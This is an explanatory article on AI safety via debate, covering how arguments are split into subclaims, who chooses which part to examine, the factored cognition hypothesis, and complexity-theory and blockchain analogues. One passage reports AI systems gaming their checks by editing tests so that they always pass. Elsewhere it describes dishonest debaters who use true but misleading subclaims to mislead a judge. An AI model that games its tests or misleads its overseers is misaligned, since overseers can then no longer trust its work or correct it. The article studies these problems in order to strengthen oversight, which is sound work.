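# Splitting arguments into subclaims in AI debate and choosing which one to examine

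## What is a debate in which only one part of the argument is judged?

Debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a judge, who decides which wins. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

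In many versions of debate, the judge evaluates only one small part of the argument. The debaters split the argument into smaller statements, pick one they disagree about, split that one in turn, and continue until they reach a statement small enough for the judge to check directly. The judge's verdict on that statement decides the entire debate. Much of the later work on debate concerns how to split an argument and who chooses which part to examine.

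### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

AI systems learn partly from people who rate their outputs, and training pushes the systems towards outputs that earn good ratings. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system learns by imitation. For other tasks, a person can't demonstrate what to do but can recognise success, as in their example of a robot doing a backflip. Tasks are harder still when the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong in a way the person can't see, and then someone has to point that out too.

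Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's early work with debate, give the example of a layperson who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same reason if its reward came from the same layperson. They also describe a small case that had already happened, in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator.

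Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines it by whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using substantially fewer resources. Under this definition, the overseer cannot redo the reasoning being assessed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that once AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, people may be unable to judge the systems' actions efficiently, and human feedback becomes hard to use for steering them.

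Some work avoids this problem because a machine can check it, such as a numerical answer in mathematics or a program that comes with tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that does not avoid it, in which an AI agent carries out a quantitative social science project alone. Such a project involves many decisions, each with several plausible options, and unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then picking the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would have trouble judging the finished project directly. Mistaken verdicts also do damage. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often learn to cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass, and that in some cases the bad behaviour has spread to settings unrelated to code.

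### The debate game

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. Their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction like "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a mathematical version in which the rules turn the finished debate into a number between −1 and 1. One debater receives that number as its reward and the other receives its negative.

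The reward is used to train the debaters through self-play. A system repeatedly debates copies of itself and adjusts towards whatever wins, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. People could hardly judge so many debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of them. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. The hope is that by facing an opponent rewarded for exposing its mistakes, the system will have learned to give answers that withstand criticism.

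Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, honesty is the best way to win. In the intended game, each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to lie and both may pick the true one. Experimenters usually assign the sides because they want to see whether honesty wins. The honest debater defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends a wrong one.

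A judge who could not answer a question may still be able to judge a debate about it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the idea, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. Irving and colleagues give a sharper comparison, from Go. A novice who sees one move by AlphaZero can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score.

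### Two whole speeches, or one point

An opponent helps the judge only if the opponent can bring the dispute down to something the judge can assess. In the most obvious kind of debate, each side gives a full speech and the judge picks the better one. This has much of the same problem as the example of the physicist, because the layperson now hears two physicists, each with a long and plausible case, and must still weigh the physics without understanding it.

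Irving and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure too early, because Bali looks obviously right until the passport comes up, and then Alaska looks right until Bob mentions the expedited service. The debate therefore ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready.

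The debate leaves out many points, such as Bali's beaches and the mild Alaskan summer. If Alice had answered Bob with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she would have lost, because by leaving Alaska undefended she would have conceded that Bali beats it. The full reason for the right answer includes all the points and counterpoints, which are far too many to show to anyone, and the debate follows one line of argument through them.

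This kind of debate works only if a debater can win by exposing a single flaw. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating among people, where leaving an opponent's arguments unanswered counts against a speaker. They suspect human judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one flaw. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge should count that against Bob, but may be tempted to side with him because of the convincing point, which Alice didn't answer.

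### From a pull request to a version number

The only structure in the vacation debate is that each reply answers the one before it. Neither debater has laid out a complete argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues invent a more orderly example about software.

A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes go in. Here an AI system, the coder, has written a large and complex one. An expert could read it all carefully, but doing this for every pull request during training would be slow and expensive. Instead, a second AI system, the reviewer, looks for faults, and the coder defends its work.

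The reviewer claims that a function in the program returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder responds with a step-by-step trace of what the function does with that input, ending in the correct value. The reviewer disputes only one step, where the function calls a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), and claims that the library function does not behave as the coder said. The coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production environment, where the program actually runs, has a version of the library that doesn't match that documentation. A person can then look up the version and see who is right without having understood the pull request.

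| Claim in dispute | What the coder offers in support | Where the reviewer takes the debate |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request is correct | Its functions return the right values | One function, on one input |
| That function returns the right value on that input | A step-by-step trace | The step that calls a library |
| The library function behaves as the coder says | The library's documentation | The version in production |
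| The documentation fits the version in production | Nothing further | The judge checks |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not state the split in the first row, but the story needs something like it. The table also illustrates the terms used in the rest of the subject. Each entry in the left-hand column is a claim, and the smaller statements that together are said to support it are its subclaims. A decomposition is the split plus the assertion that the subclaims jointly imply the claim. The trace is the clearest example, because if the function has ten steps and the program carries out each as the coder says, then the final value is what the coder says it is.

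Each of those ten steps may need its own argument, with further subclaims under it. Repeated splitting produces an argument tree, with the original claim at the top. A leaf is a statement at the bottom that is small enough for the judge to decide directly. The statement about the library version is the only leaf this judge sees. *Recursion* means continuing the debate on one chosen subclaim, by the same procedure, and setting the others aside. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes a tree with leaves that a human can judge and a debate that explores only a limited path down it.

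Judging only one part of an argument leaves the judge with much less to examine. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the splitting goes four levels deep, the tree has ten thousand leaves. The debate reaches one of them after four choices, and the judge decides only that leaf. Without recursion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the coder would have to document completely how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to justify judging the whole argument by one leaf.

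The last term is the selection rule, which determines who or what picks the subclaim for the next round. In the code-review story, the reviewer makes every choice. In the earlier protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss, the opponent of whoever made the argument also chooses. In their own protocol, the debater who split the claim chooses, after the opponent has assigned a probability to each subclaim.

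### Two hopes

Barnes and colleagues tested rules of this kind at OpenAI in 2019 with people as the debaters, and Barnes and Christiano continued the work into 2020 in *Debate update*. The theory has also developed since then. In 2026, Li and colleagues introduced a new protocol, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argued that any study of scalable oversight should centre on learning.

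One hope in this work is that arguments can be split. Programs seem easy to split because they already consist of functions and steps, but research projects are harder. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified, which one would believe if most of the correct published papers in the field supported the assumption. This claim splits into one subclaim per paper, but a flaw in one paper may not change what the majority supports, so finding the flaw need not refute the claim. A decomposition can also be bad because its subclaims could all be true while the claim is false. Checking any one of them, however carefully, then provides very little evidence about the claim.

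The other hope is that someone can be relied on to pick the right part. Change the code-review story slightly, so that the documentation does fit the library version in production and the bug sits in a different function. The reviewer challenges the library call anyway. The judge looks up the version, correctly finds for the coder, and so rewards a broken pull request. The judge has made no mistake at all. (Judges will make some. OpenAI's announcement lists among the open doubts that people may judge badly even after the debaters have zoomed in on the simplest disputed facts.)

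The judge is poorly placed to choose which part to examine, because choosing well seems to require the understanding of the pull request that the debate was supposed to make unnecessary. So the choice falls to the debaters, but one of them may be trying to win with a wrong answer, and the other may be honest and still not know where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that anyone who has reviewed code knows how hard it is to find bugs by reading, although the structure of the code often lets a reviewer guess fairly well where bugs are likely to be.

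## How is an argument split into parts that can be checked?

Before anyone can choose which part of an argument to examine, a debater has to divide it into parts. Suppose an inventor shows a company's boss a large box and claims that it will produce electricity forever. An engineer at the company knows that perpetual motion machines are impossible. The boss has never heard of this and doesn't know the reasoning behind it, so the engineer can't win just by saying it. The engineer could argue like this instead:

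- Energy is conserved, which means that nothing creates or destroys it and it only changes from one form to another.
- Electricity is a form of energy.
- The box has no infinite source of energy inside it.
- Together, these three statements imply that the box cannot produce electricity forever.

The statements about energy, electricity and the box are the subclaims, and the last statement connects them to the conclusion. The inventor may dispute any of the four.

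### What the inventor could dispute

Conservation of energy is probably the hardest part for the boss to assess, so the inventor might well attack it. The engineer would then split it again, into four subclaims: physicists have tested the principle many times, the confirming results outweigh the contrary ones, scientists overwhelmingly accept it, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it. This split also needs a connecting statement, that such evidence justifies great confidence in the principle. After a few more rounds, the dispute may come down to the result of a particular experiment, which the boss can run.

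A debater can have the right answer and still lose because they split the argument badly. The inventor also has a pedantic but correct objection: mass can turn into energy (as E = mc² describes), so the principle isn't strictly true as the engineer worded it. The conclusion survives because the box contains a finite amount of mass, but the engineer could still lose the debate over the wording. Barnes and Christiano found a similar weakness in an honest argument about melting icebergs. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular statement in the tree. To avoid this, the debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

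The statement that electricity is a form of energy is harder to dispute. But the boss has to know roughly what "energy" means, and if the engineer can't explain the word, the boss can't judge the statement about conservation either. The statement about the box's contents is factual, and the boss might settle it by opening the box.

The inference from the subclaims to the conclusion can also be wrong. Suppose a hidden cable feeds the box from outside. Energy is still conserved, electricity is still energy, and there is still no infinite source inside the box, but the box will run for as long as someone supplies power through the cable. The engineer forgot to rule out energy coming in from elsewhere. An inventor who could dispute only the subclaims could not point this out, since all of them are true.

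### True statements with a misleading implication

In that case the gap was in the honest debater's argument, and an extra subclaim would fix it. Dishonest debaters can leave such gaps on purpose. For example, the inventor might light a lamp by plugging it into the box, which the boss would find very convincing. The inventor's subclaim that the box produces electricity is true, so the engineer would lose by disputing it. The engineer needs to argue instead that the lamp would light up just the same if the box were going to run down next week.

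In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and colleagues saw that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack such an argument, without presenting one of their own to the judge. Their rules from early 2020 therefore have both debaters present a case of two to four claims in every round. Each debater may then object to particular claims in the other's case or to its overall structure.

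One of their worked debates, about counting prime numbers, includes an example of an objection to structure. The dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, adding the three primes up to 5 to two more between 5 and 10. There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If 5 belongs to both ranges, both counts are right and the mistake is in the addition, which counts 5 twice. If 5 belongs only to the lower range, the addition is fine but the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime left. The honest debater can win in either case, but in the first case only by disputing that the two counts add up to the total.

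By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had made the inference from the claims to the answer a standard part of every round. Debaters had been choosing one claim to recurse on, which left an honest debater with nothing useful to choose when the opponent's claims were all true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "meta-debate" question to each argument, which asks which answer is better given the questions and answers provided in that round. If the dishonest debater's statements don't support the dishonest answer, the honest debater can recurse on this question and explain why the implication is misleading.

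Every question under these rules, including the meta-debate question, compares two answers. Barnes and Christiano wanted to avoid deciding whether a statement is "true" in an absolute sense, which can be unclear even for a short sentence like "The King of France is bald". In each round the debaters pose and answer subquestions, and each may propose a different answer to the other's subquestions. An argument for the dishonest answer is then flawed when either a statement doesn't follow from those beneath it or the dishonest answer to some subquestion is obviously worse than the honest one.

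A debate about an inference needs its own argument, which also has subclaims and an inference. In the lamp example, the engineer might say that batteries also light lamps and that batteries run down, and the inventor could ask what batteries have to do with the box. This could go on indefinitely unless the debaters reach a step so small that the judge can see that it follows. So the judge has to be able to check small inferences as well as small facts.

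### The formal version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a split mathematically. Each claim splits into q subclaims (the width), and the splitting continues for d levels (the depth), so the resulting tree has up to q^d leaves. At the leaves, they use a *human-judgement oracle*, a formal stand-in for asking the judge one question and getting an answer.

Above the leaves, a function called M_D works out the answer to each claim from the answers to its subclaims. Write x for a claim, y₁, …, y_q for its subclaims and z₁, …, z_q for their answers, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The answer to x is then

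M_D(x, y₁, …, y_q, z₁, …, z_q).

A split is correct if this function gives the right answer for x whenever it receives the right answers for the subclaims. If every split and every leaf answer is correct, working up the tree level by level gives the correct answer at the top.

Their basic example is a long computation. Suppose the claim is that a computer carried out 1,024 steps correctly. It splits into two claims, that the first 512 steps were correct and that the last 512 were, and each of these splits in half again. After ten rounds of halving, each leaf is a claim about a single step. The width is 2, the depth is 10, and M_D is the logical AND, which gives 1 only if both halves are correct. Halving is an easy case because nobody could reasonably deny that a computation is correct if both halves are.

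Li and colleagues allow M_D to be a rule other than AND, such as a majority vote, and assume that everyone agrees on the rule before the debate begins. Their M_D can also reject a split, and a person must be able to verify easily that the splits it accepts are valid. It may reject a correct split for being hard to verify, but they consider it useful as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid splits.

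The formal theory doesn't need a meta-debate question because it requires every inference to be easy to check from the start. This is a strong requirement for ordinary arguments. In Li and colleagues' example of the statistical assumption, someone could reasonably doubt that a majority of papers settles the matter, for instance because the papers might all have copied the same mistake. In a debate in English, the debaters' disagreement may be about how to combine the subclaims.

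The limit on depth also stops a player from defending a false claim forever. In the comments under his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the researcher Abram Demski describes a player who claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. The inference is valid, but the subclaim is false. The player can then defend 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Any judge can do these sums, but with claims that a judge can't check, the player could keep moving the false statement one level down and never reach a leaf. A fixed depth forces the player to eventually present a false statement to the judge, but it also rules out true answers that need a deeper tree.

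### How sure the judge has to be

When M_D is an AND at every level, the claim at the top is true only if every leaf is true, and small doubts about the leaves add up quickly. Suppose an argument needs 30 subclaims, each is 99% likely to be true, and they are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all of them are true is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

So a person can be 99% sure of every part of an argument but only 74% sure of the whole. To be 90% sure of the whole, they would need to be about 99.65% sure of each part.

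| Confidence in each of 30 independent subclaims | Chance that all 30 are true |
|---|---|
| 96% | 29% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.65% | 90% |
| 99.97% | 99% |

Thirty statements is a realistic size for an argument, and perhaps a low one. Barnes and Christiano drew up trees for honest arguments about physics problems, and each tree had around 30 statements with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' probabilities for a leaf never differed by more than roughly 100% versus 96%. Even this small difference matters, because someone who gives each of 30 independent steps a 96% chance should think the conclusion is probably false. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. Larger trees require much more confidence in each leaf. A conjunction of ten thousand independent leaves is 90% likely only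 if each leaf has about a one in 95,000 chance of error.

Multiplying subclaims' probabilities gives the wrong result when the subclaims depend on one another. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, a dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater is sure that the honest answer is right, so A and B can't both be true. But the honest debater doesn't know which is false, and gives each a 50% chance of being true. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are true, but the honest debater believes the chance is zero. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, debaters therefore state probabilities conditional on the earlier answers. Here the honest debater would give A 50%, and B 0% if A is true.

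Dependence between subclaims can also make the whole argument more likely to be right. If the same good textbook supports all 30 subclaims, they may well all be right together, and the chance that the whole argument is right is higher than 74%.

Some arguments don't need all their parts to be true. In the earlier example of a vote among papers, suppose there are 99 papers. If the debater claims that 66 of them support the assumption, 17 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, but if the debater claims only 50, one wrong paper is enough. Li and colleagues think one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends so delicately on each piece of evidence when fuzzy human judgement has to assess each piece. Their protocol makes a debater lose for offering such a split, even if all 50 papers are correct.

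### The factored cognition hypothesis

So far it has been possible to split the right answer, though splitting it well took some care. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that this is generally possible. Roughly, what a model knows has some supporting argument in which a person could check every step, though the whole argument may be far too long for anyone to read. Barnes and Christiano think this is plausible for a substantial proportion of what a model knows. They relate it to a thought experiment in which a person answers a hard question by passing subquestions to copies of themselves, who pass on subquestions of their own, and so on.

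The argument doesn't have to match how the model reached its answer. The model may have used shortcuts that no person could follow, and in a debate it would have to justify them to the judge or give a longer argument that doesn't use them. Honest human experts already have this problem, because they often skip steps when they trust an intuition.

The hypothesis is in doubt because some knowledge may not come from steps. Barnes and Christiano roughly divide knowledge into what people learn through step-by-step reasoning and what they learn by generalising from data, and debate is suited to the first kind. They observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in many past cases. The discussion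 under their post gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another will be cleaner. That feeling may be reliable, but it's hard to see how to split it into subclaims.

Barnes and colleagues tried a debate question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos clearly show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The researchers decided to avoid such questions, because they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater can offer only observations. That was sensible for testing debate rules, but AI systems learn a great deal from patterns in data, so questions of this kind could be common in practice. Barnes and Christiano suggest that this sort of knowledge may need other methods, which would give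 people reasons to trust how a model generalises from its training data.

The perpetual-motion argument seems to fall in between. A critic could say that without concepts like entropy and potential energy, no practical number of experiments can show that every such machine is impossible, because the boss would have to consider each type separately. The engineer can reply that the boss needs only the concepts in the part under dispute, and that the debaters can take as long as they like to explain them. The boss could read a thermometer, for example, without being a physicist. But this reply works only if someone can explain the concepts to the boss and the engineer can appeal to scientific consensus, which would not exist for a discovery that only the AI system had made.

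### Debate without the hypothesis

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski argues that debate could be worth having even if many true answers have no such tree. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's idea that if an outcome violates a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person what is wrong with it. Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a "defeater". An AI system trained to produce defeaters might learn to produce convincing objections to good proposals too, so he also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own, which explain what is wrong with them.

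In his example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second concedes. After each turn, the judge only decides whether the latest objection seems to defeat what came before. Neither system splits a claim into subclaims that jointly imply it.

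A debater who makes a seemingly decisive objection gains one point, and its opponent loses two. Demski made the penalty larger to encourage beaten debaters to concede. If the gain and loss were equal, a beaten debater would do better to try one more dishonest objection, since the debate might stop there and leave it with the last word. He doesn't expect this version to handle the huge argument trees that earlier researchers hoped for. It would suit questions where the right answer is hard to find but comes with a short explanation, such as choosing a delivery route whose length the judge can add up.

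In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can answer any question directly or can split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. The weak version requires only that a tree of subquestions exist for every question with a correct answer. A person can verify each leaf of this tree and each higher answer given the answers below it, and never approves a wrong answer when the answers below it are right. Shah argues that debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters can find the tree if they are capable enough. A debate of fixed length would also require every question to have a tree of limited depth, and Shah presumes that some questions don't.

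Shah also argued that Demski still relied on the hypothesis, since a chain of defeaters can itself be written as a tree. If the opponent concedes, the tree contains the statement that no defeater exists, and the judge accepts this on the assumption that a capable opponent would have found one. Demski answered with the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish and no surviving evidence shows it, then "fish" is the correct answer but no tree supports it, however well the debaters play. Shah replied that he had meant the best answer given what the AI systems know, which here might be that nobody can tell. He eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions don't seem to imply even the weak version.

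Shah pointed out that under the two-point penalty, an honest debater might stay silent about a lie for fear that the liar would answer with another convincing lie. Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps only under rather odd assumptions, and that debate would be in serious trouble anyway if those assumptions held.

Shah thinks that at least some good arguments must have no convincing defeater, because otherwise nothing in the debate would distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Demski is reluctant to assume this, because he suspects that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing objection to anything. He hopes that dishonest objections are harder to find than honest ones, so that training favours honesty, but he admits that it would be difficult to gain confidence in this.

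Demski's assumption seems weaker than factored cognition in one respect, because a debater only has to explain what is wrong with a bad argument, not build a complete case for the right answer. But the judge must still understand the explanation and, as one commenter adds, see that it applies to the argument in question. A physicist who only has a feeling that an approach will get messy can't give the judge such an explanation either.

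## Why can checking one part settle the whole?

Suppose an argument has ten thousand leaf subclaims and one of them is false. A judge who checks a single leaf at random will almost certainly miss it. In a debate, the judge still checks only one leaf, but a debater who is looking for a false one chooses which. If that debater knows the argument well enough, the judge can find the error with one check instead of ten thousand.

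### Following a falsehood down the tree

Say Alice makes a false claim and supports it with ten subclaims. If all ten were true and together implied the claim, the claim would be true. So at least one subclaim is false, or the inference from them fails. Her opponent, Bob, knows where the error is and challenges that part. Alice now has to defend a smaller false statement. However she splits it, some part of the new split must be wrong, and Bob challenges that part too. After enough rounds, she is defending a false subclaim or an inference small enough for the judge to check directly, so the judge sees the error and Bob wins.

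If Alice's claim is true and she argues for it well, her subclaims are true and her inferences hold at every level of the argument. Whatever Bob challenges will be true, so the debate ends at a true leaf and Alice wins.

This also works when the claim doesn't need all its subclaims to be true, as with the 99 papers. Alice says whether each paper supports the assumption, and Bob challenges one of her answers. If her answers add up to a majority when there isn't one, some of them are wrong, and Bob needs to challenge only one of those. Irving and colleagues think zooming in like this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the parts. They are less sure it works for evidence that people weigh informally. They suggest, among other things, that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated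 it.

If the judge finds that a leaf is false, Alice's argument contains a false statement, however good or bad Bob is at debating, though her claim might still be true if she argued for it badly. A true leaf shows very little by itself. To conclude that the other 9,999 are also true, the judge has to assume that Bob would have found a false one if there had been any. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go and concludes that the winner is probably the better player.

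The argument also requires the judge to be right about every leaf that the debaters could reach, not just most of them. A judge who gets 1% of leaves wrong would misjudge a hundred in a tree of ten thousand, and if Bob chooses the path, he can steer a debate about a true claim towards one of them. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about leaves where a person already believes something false. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well, but they leave open whether people are good enough judges to begin with.

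### A million steps in twenty rounds

Debaters can quickly find the faulty part of a computation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, and Alice and Bob disagree about the result. They agree on the program's starting state (everything in its memory) and on the rule that turns each state into the next. The judge can apply the rule once but can't run the whole program.

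Alice begins by stating what the memory contained halfway through, after 524,288 steps. Bob has run the program himself, so he compares her midpoint with his own. If hers is wrong, he challenges the first half. If hers is right, the error must come later, because her final result is wrong, so he challenges the second half. Either way, the disputed stretch starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one, and it is half as long as before. Alice then states the midpoint of that stretch, and the process repeats.

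The table follows a debate in which Alice's version of the run goes wrong at step 700,000 and stays wrong afterwards.

| Round | Alice states the memory after step | Bob finds it | Stretch still in dispute | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Right | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Wrong | 524,288 to 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Right | 655,360 to 786,432 | 131,072 |
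| 4 | 720,896 | Wrong | 655,360 to 720,896 | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Right | 699,999 to 700,000 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the judge applies the rule once to the state after step 699,999 and gets something different from what Alice claimed. If Alice's result had been correct, she would have stated the true midpoint every time, and the last step would have passed the judge's check whichever halves Bob chose.

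Alice can invent a new midpoint in every round instead of sticking to one faulty run. This doesn't help her, because a true midpoint puts the fault in the second half and a false one puts it in the first. Hearing Bob's choice before stating the midpoint would help her. If he had already committed to the first half, she could give the true midpoint, and he would search a half that contains no mistake.

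Doubling the program's length adds only one round, so a program of a trillion steps needs about 40 rounds. Irving and colleagues think the same rearrangement is possible for other arguments that seem long because each part follows from the one before. A debater states the conclusion of the first half, and then someone chooses which half to discuss.

Halving fails if the steps involve chance. Suppose each step includes a coin toss and Alice reports a million heads in a row. Bob can't point to a wrong step, because any one toss could have come up heads, but the whole run is practically impossible. Irving and colleagues note that fixing all the tosses in advance, as part of the question, solves the problem in theory, but they think real systems probably couldn't learn to debate that way, especially about chaotic processes. Bob might instead point to an implausible overall measure, such as the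 share of heads, but they doubt that a suitable measure always exists.

### Which questions a debate can settle

Complexity theory sorts questions by how the work of answering them grows with the length of the question, n. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The following classes contain yes-or-no questions:

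- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. An example is whether a large Sudoku grid has a solution.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

*Complexity Theory as Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, describes P in terms of short "zero-player games", which run by fixed rules once set up. In this framing, NP resembles a one-player puzzle and PSPACE a two-player game.

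Irving and colleagues build up to debate in the same way, with a judge who can do only polynomial-time work. A judge working alone can settle the questions in P. If Alice may offer a proof, x, the judge can settle those in NP. If Bob may then reply with an objection, y, the answer is "yes" when Alice has some x that survives every y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Here q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If both debaters play optimally and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

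Halving explains why. If it takes m bits to describe a computer's entire state, the computer has only 2ᵐ possible states. A computer that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so any computation that finishes takes fewer than 2ᵐ steps. Halving that many steps until one is left takes at most m rounds, and in each round Alice writes down one state of m bits. For a question in PSPACE, m is polynomial in n, so the whole debate has polynomial length and ends with one step for the judge to check. Debates of this length can't decide questions outside PSPACE, because a computer could find out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn and reusing the same memory.

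Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers that can be written with n binary digits. Alice states the count for the whole range and for the lower half. If the total is wrong, she has miscounted one of the halves, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range until it contains a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, this takes about 1,000 rounds.

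The debaters' task is much harder. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ operations for such numbers, which is about 3 followed by 150 zeros. No real debater could find the correct counts this way, so Bob would have nothing to compare Alice's counts with. The theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect trained AI systems to answer everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, in principle, the limit is how capable the systems are and how well people can train them, not the judge's feedback.

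Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider unlimited computing power too strong an assumption. Bob doesn't need it in the example of the million-step program, since he only has to run the program. The assumption matters when Bob can tell that Alice's conclusion is wrong but can't work out which of her subclaims is false.

### The same game before AI

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had proved the PSPACE result in 1981, in different terms. Feigenbaum (1998) describes their set-up in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. Two players with unlimited computing power argue over a yes-or-no question by taking turns writing on a tape that both can read. After polynomially many rounds, a polynomial-time referee reads everything and decides who is right. Such a referee can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

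Feige and Kilian (1997) studied a referee who talks to each player privately, so neither knows everything the other has said. The players remember their own conversations with the referee and may choose their moves partly at random, and the referee must be right at least two thirds of the time. Under these rules, one round is enough for PSPACE, and polynomially many are enough for EXP, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time. Feigenbaum reports that this rises to NEXP when the player defending the claim can't remember its own earlier moves.

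Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned the idea into a practical way of buying computation. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers that it doesn't trust. The client is guaranteed to find the correct answer if at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the computation's length. They also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

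These servers don't need unlimited computing power, because the job is feasible for them. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes protocols of this kind as simpler and much more efficient than those in which the client checks a single untrusted server. When two servers disagree, the client only has to find out which is wrong, rather than needing a proof that the answer is right, as it would with one server.

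### Disputes on a blockchain

A method closely related to the million-step debate settles disputes about money on blockchains such as Ethereum. Every computer in a blockchain's network repeats every computation, which makes computing there slow and expensive. Systems called rollups therefore run programs elsewhere and post only the results to the blockchain. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains what happens when two parties post different results for the same program.

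The blockchain serves as the judge, but it can't practically read the program's whole memory even once. Each party therefore posts a hash of the memory, a short fingerprint designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different memories that share it. The blockchain runs a binary search over the parties' hashes to find a step before which they match and after which they differ. One party then submits the pieces of memory that this step reads or changes, along with data showing that those pieces fit the agreed hash. The blockchain carries out the step, and that party wins if the resulting hash is the one it claimed.

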